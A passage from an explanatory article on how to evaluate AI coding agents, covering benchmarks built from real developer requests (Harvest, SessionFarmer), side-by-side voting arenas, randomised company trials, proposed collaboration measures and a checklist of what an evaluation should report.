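*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Harvest, a benchmark built from requests that Meta's developers had typed to a coding assistant. Each task starts from the current code with a merged change reversed. The agent gets the original request, and fail-to-pass tests check whether its patch works. Harvest uses the current code because Meta's search tools cover only the latest version and its old compilers expire, though restoring the old code would be simpler. The benchmark needs regular rebuilding for the same reasons, and rebuilding also keeps its answers out of training data.

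Automatic filters narrowed tens of thousands of changes down to 132 tasks by removing requests that tests can't check, tests unrelated to the change, and tests that fail only because of infrastructure problems. The filter for untestable requests matched human judgments on 87 of 100 samples, about as often as the two annotators had agreed with each other before discussion (85).

Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within about a point of one another, less than the variation between runs. Jha and colleagues therefore advise using the results to separate tiers of models, not to rank the top three. Harvest was also useful for deciding whether to add notes about the codebase to a scaffold. The notes raised the solve rate by 6.4 points in a basic scaffold but didn't help in one with better search tools.

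Harvest uses real wording for its requests, but they aren't a typical selection because its filters drop ambiguous requests, changes to visual design and anything that took more than one message. It therefore contains little of the work where developers had to steer the assistant.

#### Replaying past tasks

*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* includes coding work that took several messages. Its software, SessionFarmer, reads all the conversations behind a change, writes one complete task statement and creates new tests. Reading past the first message matters because 87.6% of the tasks include requirements that developers stated or revised later.

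The team turned 375 sessions from one company's repository into 56 tasks. Four engineers who had written the original code reviewed half the tasks and accepted the task statement in every review that reached that step.

Results from a team's own code can differ from those from public projects. A code quality check rejected 12.6% of the test-passing patches for the company's tasks, compared with 2.1% for public projects. The new tests are still unreliable. On 30 public tasks, the tests SessionFarmer had revised rejected 34% of one model's correct patches and 49% of another's, according to an AI judge. A set of 56 tasks is enough for a team to rule out a poor model, but too small to choose between two good ones.

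#### Side-by-side voting

Voting lets developers apply their own standards. *Copilot Arena* (2025) shows them two completions of their code from different models, and accepting one counts as a vote for it. The completions appear in random order, and neither is shown until both are ready, so speed can't affect the vote. *BigCodeArena* (2025) hides the models' names and lets people run both programs before voting.

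Each vote takes little effort, but a comparison needs about 400 of them to bring the 95% margin of error on a preference down to 5 percentage points. Voters can also judge only what they see at the time. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) collected 6,858 votes between pairs of websites, keeping those where the person had spent between one and ten minutes trying them. In that time, a person can notice a broken button but not a design that will be hard to change next year. The dataset also leaves out ties, so the models look more different than they would to a typical user.

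#### Randomised trials within a company

Of these methods, only a trial can measure supervision cost directly. The company randomly assigns each new task to Model A or Model B, hides the model's name and records every minute people spend on the task, including a colleague's review. METR's second trial had problems because developers refused to work without AI. Comparing two models mostly avoids this, because every developer still works with an AI agent.

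The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose tasks take an average of 40 minutes of human time, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes. The company needs about 256 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-minute difference. Twenty developers who each finish five tasks a week would need just over five weeks to compare two models. A small team that tries each model on 20 tasks could reliably detect only a difference of about 36 minutes.

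Jha and colleagues also describe shadow deployment, in which a new agent works on real requests but users never see its output. This protects users from a bad model, but the results aren't reproducible. Because nobody reads the agent's work, shadow deployment also can't measure the time people would have spent on it.

A large company can use public scores to make a shortlist, replay its own tasks to cut the list to two or three models, and try those in a trial. A small team would learn more from timing its reviews for a few weeks than from a two-point difference on a leaderboard.

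### Should researchers measure collaboration?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that the field has focused too much on what agents can do alone. They say that as agents get better at writing code, their usefulness becomes limited by whether people can direct them and check their work. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, agents' patches are consistently longer than the human fixes, even when the agents' success rates are high.

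The paper proposes four things to measure, illustrated here with the date-export bug.

| Quality | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | How closely the agent's understanding of the task matches the user's | The agent understands that exported dates should match the invoice page. |
| Steerability | How closely the agent's behaviour after an intervention matches what the user wanted | Told to leave the PDF export alone, it does so and carries on. |
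| Verifiability | How often people judge the agent's work correctly | The developer notices that Berlin dates are now wrong. |
| Adaptability | How much performance improves with experience | Next week, the agent uses the existing date function without a reminder. |

Each measure has a formula. Verifiability, for instance, is the expected agreement between a person's verdict and the correct one. If a developer judges 17 of 20 patches correctly, verifiability is 0.85.

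That formula leaves out review time, so a patch that takes three hours to judge correctly scores the same as one that takes five minutes. Wang and colleagues leave open the question of how much effort a judgment should take. Their measures also need data on what users wanted and how they intervened, which is expensive to collect. They suggest better simulated users and tools that gather data during ordinary work.

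Collaboration may matter less as agents become more autonomous. If agents rarely need correcting, steerability won't affect the total cost much. There is some evidence of growing autonomy at OpenAI, where the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without help doubled between March and October 2026.

Wang and colleagues argue that people's work will move from writing code to specifying and evaluating it, because many decisions depend on personal taste or on facts that only one person knows. The two-model example supports part of this. If both models always succeeded, Model A would still take 30 minutes of human time per task and Model B would take 20. This 10-minute gap would be slightly larger than the current one and would come entirely from review.

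The reply is stronger for work that nobody needs to review, such as a throwaway script. Riskier changes will probably need human judgment for longer, so measures of how easily people can check the work should outlast measures of how well an agent takes corrections.

### What an evaluation should report

Developers also care about behaviour that a success rate doesn't cover. Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025), in *From Correctness to Collaboration*, studied 91 sets of rules that engineers at a large technology company had written for their coding agent. The rules told it to follow project conventions, run tests before finishing, make no unrelated changes and ask when unsure, among other things. An evaluation meant to help people choose a model should therefore report:

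- **The system:** the model version, effort setting, scaffold, tools and time limit.
- **The tasks:** where they came from, how many there were, and what kinds of work the selection left out.
- **The requests:** their typical length, what information they omitted, and each model's results with and without that information.
- **The success rate:** its margin of error, the number of runs, and how often repeated runs of the same task gave different results.
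- **The grading:** how often the tests or judges rejected correct work and accepted faulty work in a sample that people checked.
- **Acceptance:** the share of patches that maintainers would merge, and the share of human patches that the same maintainers accepted without knowing who wrote them.
- **Human time:** the supervision cost in minutes, including time spent on abandoned tasks.
- **The size of the job for the reviewer:** the number of lines changed, and how many had nothing to do with the request.
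- **Interaction:** the number of questions and corrections per task, and how often the agent forgot an earlier instruction.
- **Later faults:** the share of accepted patches that needed a fix within a set period, such as three months.
- **Money:** the computing cost per accepted change, including failed attempts.
- **Interests:** who owns the benchmark, who ran it, and whether anyone used it while developing one of the models.
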